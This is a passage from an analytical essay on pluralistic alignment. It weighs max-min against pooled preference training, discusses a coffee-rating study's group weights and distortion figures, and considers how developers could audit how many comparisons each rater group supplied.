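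The losses may have been avoidable. Weighted by the groups' 10:1 shares, the max-min policies' win rates are 57.7%, 54.6% and 57.6% on the three datasets, compared with 54.2%, 53.2% and 55.0% for the pooled policies. Max-min training therefore scored higher even with the majority weighted more heavily. If these differences are real, pooled training missed a policy that was better for both groups. But they are within the noise of 50 prompts, and the max-min policies may have learned from more minority data. The question about welfare has no answer here, because GPT-4's choices are the only measure of what either group wants.

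The coffee ratings allow better answers. Nash learning served the whole sample almost as well as any fixed mix could, so the subgroups would probably still lose out under the mix with the best average, though two mixes with nearly the same average can treat a subgroup differently. Brodkey and colleagues have published the ratings and their code, so anyone could check by computing that mix and what each subgroup gets from it.

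The group-conditioned policy, which left every group better off, also slightly outperformed the best fixed mix for the sample as a whole (distortion of 0.992). That doesn't show that one mix for everybody could have raised the average without harming anyone. With four coffees and five overlapping subgroups to protect, there may have been little or no room to do so.

The weights in the coffee study are easier to judge. Using one comparison per person is defensible, but the sample included only people who took part in a coffee tasting. Women made up 23% of it, about half their share of the adult population. A developer who wanted to serve that population would have to correct the weights before calling the women's loss a tradeoff. The study also treats ratings as utilities, so it can't detect when a group enjoys something that is bad for its welfare.

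The five-country survey experiment found no absolute loss in how well the model fitted any country, so there is no loss for these tests to classify. For released chatbots, outsiders lack the data to compare the model with an exact sum or an alternative policy. The question about weights requires much less data. A developer that keeps records of its raters can count how many comparisons each group supplied on each kind of prompt and check those counts against the shares it is willing to defend.
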